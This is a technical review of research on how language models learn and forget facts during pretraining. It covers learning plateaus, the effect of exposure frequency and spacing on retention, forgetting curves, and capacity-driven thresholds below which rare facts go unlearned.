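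The sequential-learning theorem requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations and D is the number of answers per relation. That is 128 subjects for this example, but the run had only 16, so the stages can appear with far fewer subjects than the proof requires. A version with ordinary softmax attention and random token vectors also had a stage in which it had learned the relations but not the subjects.

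The theorem does not give the number of exposures the model needs, because it assumes an average over all possible examples, which removes any uncertainty from having seen only a few. Vural and colleagues dropped that assumption and let the token vectors overlap. Their model has to find one informative token among L. With V associations to learn and N training examples, each association appears N/V times on average.

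Learning succeeds when the signal that directs attention to the right token outweighs several kinds of noise. One of these comes from the random input weights of the feed-forward layer. Overcoming it requires, up to logarithmic factors,

N/V ≳ L² / (d√m)

where d is the length of the token vectors and m is the number of feed-forward neurons. When this noise is the limiting factor, doubling the sequence length quadruples the exposures needed, and doubling d halves them. Other noise terms set further conditions, and the model needs at least about log V exposures per association in any case, so that none is missing from the data. With only three gradient steps and an informative token that is already marked, the analysis cannot describe a whole plateau. But it does connect the formation of attention to exposure count, which the earlier theorem could not do.

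### Too few exposures or slow optimization

Zucchet and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. The optimization explanation is that the network may be near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss is not at its minimum. The statistical explanation is that the network may need to see several biographies of the same person, because it cannot tell from one whether a major belongs to that person or is just a random draw. They take the nearly linear growth of the plateau with population size as support for the statistical explanation.

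That evidence is weaker than it seems, because slow optimization could also make the plateau lengthen as the number of subjects grows. In Nichani and colleagues' model, each of S subjects appears in 1/S of the examples. Under plain gradient descent, the weights for a subject should grow at a rate proportional to 1/S, so the plateau should lengthen roughly in proportion to S. Adam rescales its steps, so the relation may differ in practice. This model and the toy model of Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues both have plateaus even when the gradient is exact, so a plateau does not require a shortage of examples.

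Attention patching is evidence against the simplest statistical explanation, that the plateau lasts until the model has seen each person enough times. The patched model had seen each person no more often than an ordinary model at the same step, yet it learned without a plateau. Those exposures were evidently enough once the model attended to the right tokens. However, the attention patterns came from a checkpoint that had already trained on many biographies, so they included what it had learned about which tokens matter. A model may still need repeated exposures to discover that names matter at all.

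The two explanations probably describe parts of one process. Repetition strengthens the signal from the name relative to the noise from other tokens, which lets the optimizer leave the flat region sooner.

### Uneven data and warm-ups

If the circuit works for everyone once it has formed, a few very common people should be enough to build it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people more common than others. They ranked the population and sampled the person at rank i with a probability proportional to

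i^(−α)

The parameter α sets how unevenly people appear in the training data, from all people appearing equally often at α = 0 to a Zipf distribution at α = 1. With a training budget of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size.

With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person would have about 23,000 of the run's two million biographies, and the thousand most common people would have about a quarter of the total. The least common person would have about ten, compared with 32 if everyone were equally common. Higher values of α lengthened the plateau again, probably because the network began to overfit to the most common people instead of learning a circuit that works for others.

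After the plateau, uneven data becomes a disadvantage. Each person counts equally in the measure of total knowledge, so progress soon depends on the least common people, who get fewer exposures when the data is uneven. The best value of α is therefore a compromise between shortening the plateau and learning these people afterwards. It was higher when the population was larger or the run shorter, because the plateau then took up a larger share of training.

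The toy model of Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues gives a similar result. If the relevant vector is the same one in a fraction p of the examples, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For vectors of 64 numbers, p = 0.1 shortens the plateau by about 17 percent, and p = 0.5 cuts it to about a quarter of its length. The plateau is also shorter for examples without the repeated vector, because the attention learned from repetition works for them too. But the gain is temporary, because the model later learns the less common directions more slowly.

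This helps explain an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models learned more about ordinary people when the training data also contained "celebrities" with many biographies each. Zucchet and colleagues found that including celebrities gave about the same benefit as the power-law distribution. The effect may have been larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where each ordinary person had only one biography.

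Changing the data during training can avoid the compromise. In the warm-up runs, the network first trained on a subset of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on the whole population, with everyone appearing equally often. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the network got 94.92 percent of attributes correct by the end.

The subsets that worked best were large, so the team checked whether the advantage came only from training on fewer people. They trained another network on just 83,000 people for the whole run. It got 97.72 percent of those people's attributes right, which is only 63.26 percent when measured over the full population. The warm-up therefore did more than concentrate training on a subset. A better warm-up schedule may exist, since the team tried only a coarse grid.

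Zucchet and colleagues also infer that a model does not retain the facts it sees before the end of the plateau, and suggest using synthetic data during that period. If the inference is right, an exposure count can be misleading when many of the exposures come very early in training, because they may help build the circuit without the model retaining the fact.

### Familiar names first

Frequency also affects which shortcuts a model uses before it learns to use facts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. To answer them properly, a model has to recall information about both countries and compare them.

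The team trained models with 163 million weights on web text, to which they added sentences stating such comparisons. At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the model's choices from three features: which name had appeared more often in training so far, which name came first in the question, and which country is actually larger. They measured each feature's importance by how much worse the regression predicted the choices without it.

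When comparison sentences made up 0.1 percent of the data, the models first favoured the more common name. This tendency peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The models then favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly chose the larger country. Models trained with 1 percent comparison sentences skipped the position stage, while those trained with 0.01 percent or none never got beyond that stage.

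Chan and colleagues then selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The preference for common names weakened, and the models learned to compare countries sooner. This seems to contradict the finding that uneven data shortens the plateau. (Their paper describes Zucchet and colleagues as finding a shorter plateau with more balanced data, but the result was the reverse.)

The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Chan and colleagues' data, larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and number of mentions is 0.62), so choosing the familiar name often works. Balanced text makes this shortcut less useful. In the biographies, a person's frequency doesn't predict their major, so uneven data offers no such shortcut. Chan and colleagues' data also covers only 215 countries and territories, while the biographies cover tens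 of thousands of people, so a model may see each country often enough without extra repetition. Selecting text by country also changes its subject matter, which may have affected the result.

The same order of stages appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text with no added comparisons. The 32-billion-weight model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model after about a trillion, while the two smaller models never did. At the first available checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Those 15 included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer is the smaller value, for which the more familiar name is usually wrong. The early preference therefore seems to reflect familiarity rather than partial knowledge.

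### Signs of the same process in large models

Large models trained on natural text may well go through a similar plateau before they recall facts, but the evidence is indirect, partly because the plateau could be over before the first public checkpoint. The standard biography run covers at most about a billion tokens, while the first public checkpoint comes after two billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model.

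Attention circuits seem to form early in models of this size. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked the development of induction heads in OLMo 1B, OLMoE and Pythia 1B. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt, an induction head helps predict B when A appears again. In all three models, two thirds or slightly fewer of the heads that passed Xu's test at the end of training had already passed it within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. In Pythia, the strongest of these heads showed almost no sign of the pattern at one billion tokens and a very strong one at six billion.

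The particular heads changed even though the ability remained. The heads that first passed the test and those that passed it at the end overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely. These results concern copying from the prompt, so they don't show when the circuits that recall facts from the weights form. They suggest, however, that a circuit's early appearance doesn't fix which heads it will use later.

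Attention patterns can also be misleading about when a circuit forms. According to *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), some heads in OLMo 1B that later focus on the first token already affected accuracy at two billion tokens, before they developed that pattern. In Pythia, heads that focus on the previous token developed their pattern first, and only later did removing them make a measurable difference. This is a good reason to give more weight to the patching experiment than to the measured rise in attention to names.

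In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall directly in OLMo-7B. They used 160 facts, 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and the final model. They traced each predicted token back through the network to the attention heads and feed-forward layers that contributed to it. They then sorted these components by whether they contributed to text in general, to many answers for one relation, or only to particular facts.

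Most heads active at the first checkpoint were general, and more specialized heads joined later. The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024 in the model. The number that contributed only to particular facts rose from 11 to 99, but the heads in this group changed a great deal. The group at 838 billion tokens had an overlap of only 0.2 with the group in the final model, though about two thirds of training lay between them. Feed-forward layers seemed steadier, but the method treats each layer as a single unit and could easily miss changes among its thousands of neurons.

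The model also learned some kinds of fact sooner than others. It reached 80 percent accuracy after about 100 billion tokens on a group of relations whose answers are mostly places, but needed almost 300 billion for relations whose answers are people's names. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places. The difference in timing fits the idea that different facts become available at different times, but the study has no checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so it cannot show whether a shared plateau came first.

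Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued pretraining existing models on invented biographies, so they could observe learning from the start. They estimated how much each connection between model components affected the answer and kept the most important connections as the circuit. At first the circuit changed quickly, and importance within it became concentrated in fewer connections. Its structure changed much more slowly after the seventh pass through the data in the smallest GPT-2 model, and after the first pass in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5.

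In GPT-2, attention heads that bring information from the subject to the last position appeared in the middle and upper layers before the turning point. Afterwards, the lower layers increasingly enriched the representation of the subject. The biography experiments would lead us to expect this order, in which the attention that extracts facts forms before most of the facts are stored.

To see whether the structure mattered, Ou and colleagues took the set of connections from one checkpoint and tested it with the weights from every other checkpoint. The choice of set made no difference with weights from before the turning point, but with later weights, sets chosen after the turning point performed 54 percent better on average than those chosen before it.

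It is somewhat surprising that these models needed a formation phase, since they could already recall facts from their original training. In Zucchet and colleagues' small models, attention patterns hardly changed when training moved on to new people. Part of what Ou and colleagues observed may be the models adapting to the wording of the biographies. The early circuits are also hard to interpret because the scores measure which connections matter for an answer the model has not yet learned.

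## How repeated exposures add up and fade

Once a model can learn facts, how quickly it learns a new one depends on how much it gains from each exposure and how much of that gain remains when the fact next appears. Chang and colleagues measured both by inserting passages about invented subjects into OLMo's training data and testing the model after every training step.

The researchers wrote 120 passages. The model trained on 40 of them in ten different wordings, 100 steps apart, on another 40 ten times in identical form on the same schedule, and on the last 40 only once. Each passage had 15 probes (1,800 in all): five repeated a sentence from it, five paraphrased one and five combined several sentences. The runs started from checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight and a 7-billion-weight model that had already trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. The insertions stopped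 after 1,000 steps, and training on ordinary text continued for another 1,500.

### What one exposure adds

The log probability of the correct answer jumped after each exposure and then slipped back. The jump took several steps to complete because the optimizer carries momentum from one step to the next, so the team took the highest value within 50 steps as the peak. If ℓ is the log probability of the answer, the effectivity of exposure i is the size of its jump:

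effectivity = ℓ(peak after exposure i) − ℓ(just before exposure i)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

If ten exposures raise the log probability from −12 to −8 and it later falls to −10, retainability is 0.5 because half the gain remains. Retainability reaches zero when the log probability returns to −12.

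Effectivity was higher in the larger model, even at the same learning rate. It was highest for the first exposure to a passage and roughly constant after that. It did not improve with training. The checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than the one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps because the model sees more facts more often, rather than because it gets better at learning them. The earliest 1-billion-weight checkpoint was an exception. Its log probabilities fluctuated widely, so small models may need more training before they can learn facts steadily. The gain from an exposure also depends on the optimizer. Lu and Zhang showed that Adam takes shorter steps when gradients are noisy, which affects how much the model gains.

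### How the gains fade

After the last exposure, retainability fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant a measures how fast the gain fades. These are the values for the 7-billion-weight model:

| Insertions | Probe | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Same sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
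| Duplicates | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Duplicates | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Same sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The logarithm must be in base 10. For duplicates at 500 billion tokens, tested on the same sentence, the fitted line reaches zero at a log token count of 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, far less than the 4.2 million tokens in a single training step. In base 10, it is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. The slope is also consistent with base 10, because 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000) is 1.1, close to the starting value of 1. A decay constant of 0.25 therefore means the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold.

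Gains from duplicates faded more slowly at the last checkpoint because its learning rate was lower. The difference disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate.

Duplicates produced larger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe, but their gains faded faster in seven of the nine comparisons in the table, and the two conditions ended at about the same level. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason why removing duplicates from training data helps models. The evidence is somewhat thin, because gains from duplicates faded faster in only three of six comparisons in the 1-billion-weight model, and runs with smaller batches showed no consistent difference. A clearer benefit of paraphrases is that the model did almost as well on a new wording as on the original sentence.

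Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made gains fade faster. For duplicates at the middle checkpoint, tested on the same sentence, the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the point of complete fading moved from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that shift comes from fitting 16 times as many steps into the same number of tokens. Counted in steps, the point moved only from about 25,000 to 11,000. But the training text determines how many tokens separate exposures to a fact, whatever the batch size, so on this account a smaller batch would still leave more facts unlearned.

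### The learnability threshold

If a fact reappears only after the gain from its last exposure has completely faded, the gains never add up, however long the model trains. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact.

With a decay constant of 0.25 and complete fading at 25,000 steps, the share of a gain that remains after t steps is

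R(t) = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t)

Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of log probability and that each gain fades separately. The second assumption goes beyond the data, because Chang and colleagues measured how ten gains faded together. The table shows how much gain remains just before the next exposure, late in a run of 360,000 steps (about 1.5 trillion tokens).

| Steps between exposures | Exposures in the run | Left from the last exposure | Left from all exposures |
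|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,600 | 0.60 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 30,000 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A fact that appears every 100 steps builds up a large gain, while one that appears every 30,000 steps keeps no gain from its 12 exposures. If those 12 exposures had been 100 steps apart, about 5 units of gain would have remained 100 steps after the last one.

In this example, even the frequent fact stops gaining after 25,000 steps, because from then on old gains expire as fast as new ones arrive. Adding up the remainders for a gap of s steps gives a total of roughly

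0.25 × 25,000 / (s × ln 10) ≈ 2,700 / s

Halving the gap between exposures therefore roughly doubles the total. If the model needs 20 units before the correct answer outranks the alternatives, the fact has to appear about every 130 steps, far more often than once in 25,000. This estimate is also less optimistic than Chang and colleagues' account, in which a fact that reappears soon enough keeps accumulating log probability as training continues.

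Lu and Zhang's web-text runs provide some support for a stricter threshold. Their models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures, and recall rose from 20 percent at about 10 exposures to 80 percent at about 100. In runs of about 30,500 steps, those counts correspond to gaps of about 3,000 and 300 steps. However, all the runs were the same length, so they cannot show whether the spacing or the number of exposures limited recall.

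The figure of 25,000 steps is uncertain because Chang and colleagues followed the fading for only about 1,500 steps and extrapolated the rest. Across the conditions in the first table, the extrapolated point ranges from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps. It came earlier for the 1-billion-weight model in 12 of the 13 cases they could compare, with the exception at that model's unstable earliest checkpoint. They caution that the real threshold may differ from the fitted one and probably varies between facts, depending for instance on how many related facts the training data contains. They measured only log probabilities and did not check when the model would begin to generate the answer.

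### Fading over longer stretches

A later experiment tracked single exposures for about ten times as long. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing about 0.2 percent of the training sequences with documents they chose, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. As a control, they used a run with the same data in the same order, which had been released by OLMo's maker, the Allen Institute for AI. They paired similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which one in each pair to insert and which to hold out.

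One exposure raised the log probability of a document's tokens, but the gain then faded. The model retained 68 percent of the measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The first checkpoint came about 500 steps after an exposure on average, so the true peaks were higher. The formula with complete fading at 25,000 steps gives 72, 41 and 15 percent of the gain at 500 steps. The close match is partly luck, since the model, batch size and learning-rate schedule all differ and these gains are on whole documents instead of single facts, but it makes the extrapolation more believable.

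Measuring only the final checkpoint would have missed nearly all of this forgetting. Early exposures gave documents a much larger advantage than late ones, because the learning rate was higher, but most of that advantage then faded. Documents inserted before step 4,000 peaked at an advantage of 0.084 nats per token and kept 21 percent of it, while those inserted after step 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82 percent. In the finished model, both groups therefore had about the same advantage, roughly 0.018 nats per token.

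The gain also grew almost exactly in proportion to the exposure count, from 0.023 nats per token for papers inserted once to 0.73 for papers inserted 32 times. This is expected if gains add up, at least within a run of about 24,000 steps.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of exposure count from that of spacing. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same texts into both corpora, including biographies and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each. The copies were about five times as far apart in the larger corpus. At the same exposure count, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger corpus memorized less than the one trained on the smaller corpus on nearly every task, so exposure count alone doesn't determine what a model retains. But spacing and frequency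 changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

The timing of the insertions also mattered. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training did not have them memorized at the end. One that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. The copies were equally concentrated in both quarters, so the difference between these two models must come from the training that followed the insertions, the stage of training when they occurred, or both.

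Wei and colleagues also found that, when there were many copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at giving a person's details from the name alone if the copies were paraphrased rather than identical. Paraphrasing did not help with exam questions; after training on reworded versions of a question, the model still failed to answer the original.

Whether gains fade completely matters for the threshold, because if a little of each gain were permanent, even very rare facts would eventually accumulate enough. Some earlier work found that forgetting levels off at a stable baseline. But *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that models can completely forget benchmark questions, and that even seeing a question 12 times eventually made no significant difference to accuracy. It concludes that new data is important for forgetting, which could explain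 the disagreement if the earlier models kept training on the same text.

Retention also depends on what the model trains on between exposures. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), retention of earlier facts was 37.6 percentage points higher when the model learned later facts from varied examples instead of repeated statements. The method in *When to Review* (2026) schedules repetitions of the examples a model is currently retaining poorly, and it recovers older knowledge that ordinary continued pretraining loses.

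### Frequency and recall in natural text

Nobody controls the spacing of exposures in ordinary training data, so researchers compare how often a fact appears with whether the model recalls it. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25 percent on questions with about ten relevant training documents to above 55 percent on those with about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

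*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that larger models mainly improved on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15 and 16 percent, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored 19 percent. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could, but they still failed on most obscure ones.

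Those studies tested finished models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through OLMo-7B's training. They measured exposure by counting the documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object. The logarithm of this count was weakly related to the probability of correct recall after 10,000 steps and strongly related after 30,000. After 400,000 steps, the correlation was 0.93. In English, accuracy reached about 80 percent after 50,000 steps and hardly rose after that. This early plateau is consistent with forgetting offsetting new learning, though the model may also have already learned the easy facts.

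Frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well than the correlation of 0.93 suggests. Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count in each language that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82 percent of facts correctly. Guessing that the model recalls every fact would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Roughly 200 English facts were above the cut-off, but the model got them wrong.

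The best cut-offs for other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so they don't measure how many exposures a model needs. Nearly all the cut-off's errors in Arabic were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. They found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong, which supports this explanation. But these cases were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, so some may be lucky guesses.

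### Facts that come and go

Gottesman and colleagues could track exposures more closely because LMEnt records what the text in each training step mentions. They tested their one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on the questions from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. For each interval, they counted the text chunks that named both the subject and the answer, then checked which answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

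The model was more likely to learn facts that appeared more often in training, but also more likely to forget them. It forgot 5.2 percent of facts with more than 1,000 exposures and learned 8 percent of facts with one to ten exposures. A simple threshold in exposure count cannot explain both results.

A model can only forget what it has learned, and it has learned more of the frequent facts, which helps explain these figures. An answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives can also flip back and forth with small changes in log probability. Some of the correct answers about rare facts may be guesses, since *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that accuracy on questions about countries was high regardless of popularity. Even so, more than 1,000 exposures evidently did not ensure that the model retained every fact.

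*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model may recall a fact correctly at one point and wrongly later, so there may be no single moment at which the model learns it. The paper therefore measures learning efficiency by how recall performance changes with the number of times the model encounters a fact.

Repetition can coincide with worse recall. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a LLaMA model with about a billion weights trained for 100 passes over the same documents. Its recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed. Perplexity fell and then levelled off without rising, so it did not reveal the loss of recall. The model repeatedly learned and forgot frequent entities, and hardly learned rare ones. The training updated only a small set of added weights, so full pretraining may behave differently.

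### What frequency leaves unexplained

Timing explains some of the remaining variation. LMEnt's model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. A low learning rate makes each gain smaller, but late in training there are fewer steps left to erase it. The peak also varied by relation, falling in the last interval for facts about countries and in the one before for facts about religion.

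How a text refers to a fact's subject and answer also seems to matter. Among LMEnt facts with more than ten exposures, the model did better on those whose subject and answer appeared more often by name, rather than as "he" or "the 47th president". The gap was largest above 1,000 exposures. The rarest facts showed no difference, because all their exposures used explicit names. Gottesman and colleagues present this as a correlation and suggest testing it by replacing indirect mentions with names.

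*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with both the frequency of an entity and the frequency of the particular name used in the question. A model trained on many exposures to a fact may therefore still fail when the question uses an uncommon name for the entity.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how accurately 16 models from four families recall scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variance in accuracy across all the models, and 74 to 94 percent within single families. This suggests that much of the variance left unexplained across all the models comes from differences in how developers train them. Topic frequency is also a crude measure of exposure to any one reference.

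None of the studies of natural text can show that fading prevents models from learning rare facts. A model with limited capacity might store common facts instead of rare ones, and recall would then rise with frequency even if nothing faded between exposures.

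## Why facts below a critical frequency are not learned

A model might fail to learn rare facts because it forgets them between exposures. It also has limited capacity, and storing a rare fact may lower the loss less than using that capacity for something else. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied this competition for capacity by training models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the models learned almost nothing about the people in them, even after very long training.

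### Two sharp transitions

Developers usually train language models mostly on web text, with a small share of text from curated sources that are dense with facts. In these experiments, biographies serve as the curated source, and the mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that comes from them. The experiments use Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights.

The team found that at a fixed mixing ratio, models below a critical size recalled very few of the biographies, while models above it recalled most. At a fixed model size, recall stayed near zero up to a critical mixing ratio and then rose quickly.

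The clearest case is a 70-million-weight model trained on biographies of 320,000 people at a ratio of 0.2. Its accuracy stayed near zero even though each person's biography appeared about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained on biographies alone, came close to their full capacity after 1,000 exposures.

The model was large enough to hold the facts. If each person takes about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, all 320,000 people take about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about 140 million bits.

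Longer training helped less and less as the ratio r fell. The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r. If a fact needed a fixed number of exposures, halving r would only double the training required. Under an exponential law, if lowering r from 0.8 to 0.4 quadrupled the training needed, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 would multiply it by 16.

### What a stored bit is worth

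Gu and colleagues explain both transitions by comparing training to the knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. The bag is the model's capacity, and an item's value is how much storing it lowers the loss.

If a model stores one bit about a random fact, such as which half of the list of majors contains the right one, its loss on the object is one bit lower at every exposure. The value of each stored bit is therefore the fact's exposure frequency. The patterns in web text, by contrast, vary widely in value. The first bits a model stores capture common words and grammar and reduce its loss a great deal, while each further bit reduces it less.

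A toy model has room for 60 bits. It can store any of four web patterns, or the majors of three people. The three majors take about 20 bits in total, and each person's major appears f times per million tokens.

| Item | Size (bits) | Loss saved per million tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pattern A | 20 | 160 |
| Web pattern B | 20 | 80 |
| Web pattern C | 20 | 40 |
| Web pattern D | 20 | 20 |
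| Three majors | 20 | 20f |

At f = 1.9, the majors would save 38 bits, so the best choice is patterns A, B and C, and the model learns none of the majors. At f = 2.1, the majors would save 42 bits, so they replace pattern C and the model learns all three. More training at f = 1.9 wouldn't change the outcome, because the majors are not part of the best solution.

A larger model has a lower threshold. With room for 80 bits, the model can store A, B and C with 20 bits left, so the majors only have to beat pattern D, which they do once f exceeds 1.

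In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) saw this kind of competition in models small enough to run out of capacity. They trained a transformer with about 6,000 weights on 50 sentences naming capital cities, and it learned all of them. When they added single-digit arithmetic to the training, it got only 88 percent of the capitals right. A model with about 23,000 weights learned both tasks and still got every capital right. The joint runs used the same number of training steps and the same batch size as the capitals-only runs, so the capitals also had fewer exposures, and capacity may not explain the whole drop.

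### From the knapsack to a theorem

The theory replaces the toy list with the best possible learner whose trained weights carry at most M bits of information about the data. The first theorem covers training on facts alone. Suppose that the facts take H bits in total and that each appears with the same frequency p. The lowest loss the learner can reach is then

loss = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that remains when it knows every fact. Each additional bit of capacity lowers the loss by the same amount until all the facts fit. There is no transition, because the model has nothing better to do with its capacity.

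The second theorem adds web text. Let F(m) be the lowest loss on web text that a learner can reach with m bits, and let s(m) be the slope −F′(m), the amount that one more bit would save. The slope falls as m grows. If the learner gives x bits to facts, the part of its total loss that depends on x is

(1 − r) F(M − x) + r p (H − x)

Moving one more bit from web text to facts costs (1 − r) s(M − x) and saves r p. There are therefore two simple cases:

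- If r p is less than (1 − r) s(M), even the first bit is worth more on web text, and the learner stores nothing about the facts.
- If r p is greater than (1 − r) s(M − H), even the last bit is worth more on facts, and the learner stores all of them.

Between these two points, the model stores some of the facts. As it grows through this range, every additional bit goes to facts until none are left to learn, so recall rises steeply with model size. The rise is gradual if the web curve is smooth, but it becomes a jump if the curve has straight stretches, as in the toy example, where every bit within a pattern has the same value.

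Loss on web text falls roughly as a power law in model size, so we can write F(m) = C′ + A m^(−α), where C′, A and α are constants. The slope is then αA m^(−(α+1)). When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the critical frequency of a fact is

f* = r p ≈ αA M^(−(α+1))

The biographies would fill about 11 percent of the 70-million-weight model's capacity. As a rough estimate with α = 0.283, the learner should go from storing none of the facts to storing all of them as their frequency rises by about 16 percent (ignoring the small change in 1 − r).

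The theorems describe the lowest loss that any learner with M bits could reach, not how training reaches it, so they don't predict the exponential growth in training time. Learning plausibly does slow near the threshold, though. At f = 2.1 in the toy example, swapping pattern C for the majors saves only 2 bits per million tokens, so the training signal favoring the swap is weak.

### Larger models and rarer facts

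Since capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights, the formula also predicts how the critical frequency changes with model size. With α = 0.283, the predicted exponent is 1.283, so a model ten times larger should learn facts about 19 times rarer. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152, which gives about 14 times rarer. This is good agreement for such a simple theory, but the gap grows with extrapolation to about 370 times rarer (predicted) versus 200 (measured) for a model 100 times larger.

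Doubling a fact's frequency has about the same effect on the threshold as making the model 1.7 times larger, so raising the frequency usually takes fewer resources than enlarging the model.

The team also looked for the threshold in existing models, using PopQA, the question set from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, with page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law with model size. This supports the general pattern but not the particular exponent, because the thresholds of large models lie among obscure subjects, where page views track exposure poorly.

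The power law may also explain why accuracy on rare facts rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, as Li found. Suppose a test has equally many questions from each tenfold range of frequency, and a model correctly answers all the questions above its critical frequency and none below it. Each tenfold increase in model size then adds the same number of correct answers. Li also cites a nearly linear trend for rare facts within the BLOOM family, where model size accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Neither result proves that thresholds exist, because gradual learning of each fact could produce the same trend.

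Smith and colleagues describe their formula for how well models recall scholarly references as the first to predict recall from model size and frequency together. It predicts a full recall curve, but the power law for the critical frequency had connected model size and frequency a year earlier.

### What the loss shows at the threshold

The capacity theory is a loss-based explanation because it derives the threshold entirely from minimising the training objective, without reference to attention heads or feed-forward layers. It accounts for the threshold even though the average loss may barely change when a model crosses it.

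In the toy example, learning the majors reduces the loss as much as learning pattern C at the critical frequency of f = 2, so swapping one for the other leaves the total loss unchanged. Recall jumps from none of the majors to all three, but the total loss only changes slope, from rising with f below the threshold to flat above it. In general, the lowest achievable loss cannot jump at the threshold, because both ways of using the capacity give the same loss there.

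Measured separately, loss on the biographies should fall sharply from the no-knowledge baseline, while loss on web text should rise slightly because the model retains less of what it learned about web text. If facts take up 11 percent of the model's capacity, the part of the web loss that depends on capacity rises by about 3 percent.

Gu and colleagues report a transition in validation loss as well as in accuracy, which is evidence that the scoring rule did not create the transition. But they do not specify whether the validation text is web text, biographies or a mixture. If it is biographies, a transition in loss is expected, given the jump in recall. A clear jump in the loss on the full mixture would be much more surprising, and would suggest that training had not reached the lowest loss on at least one side of the threshold.

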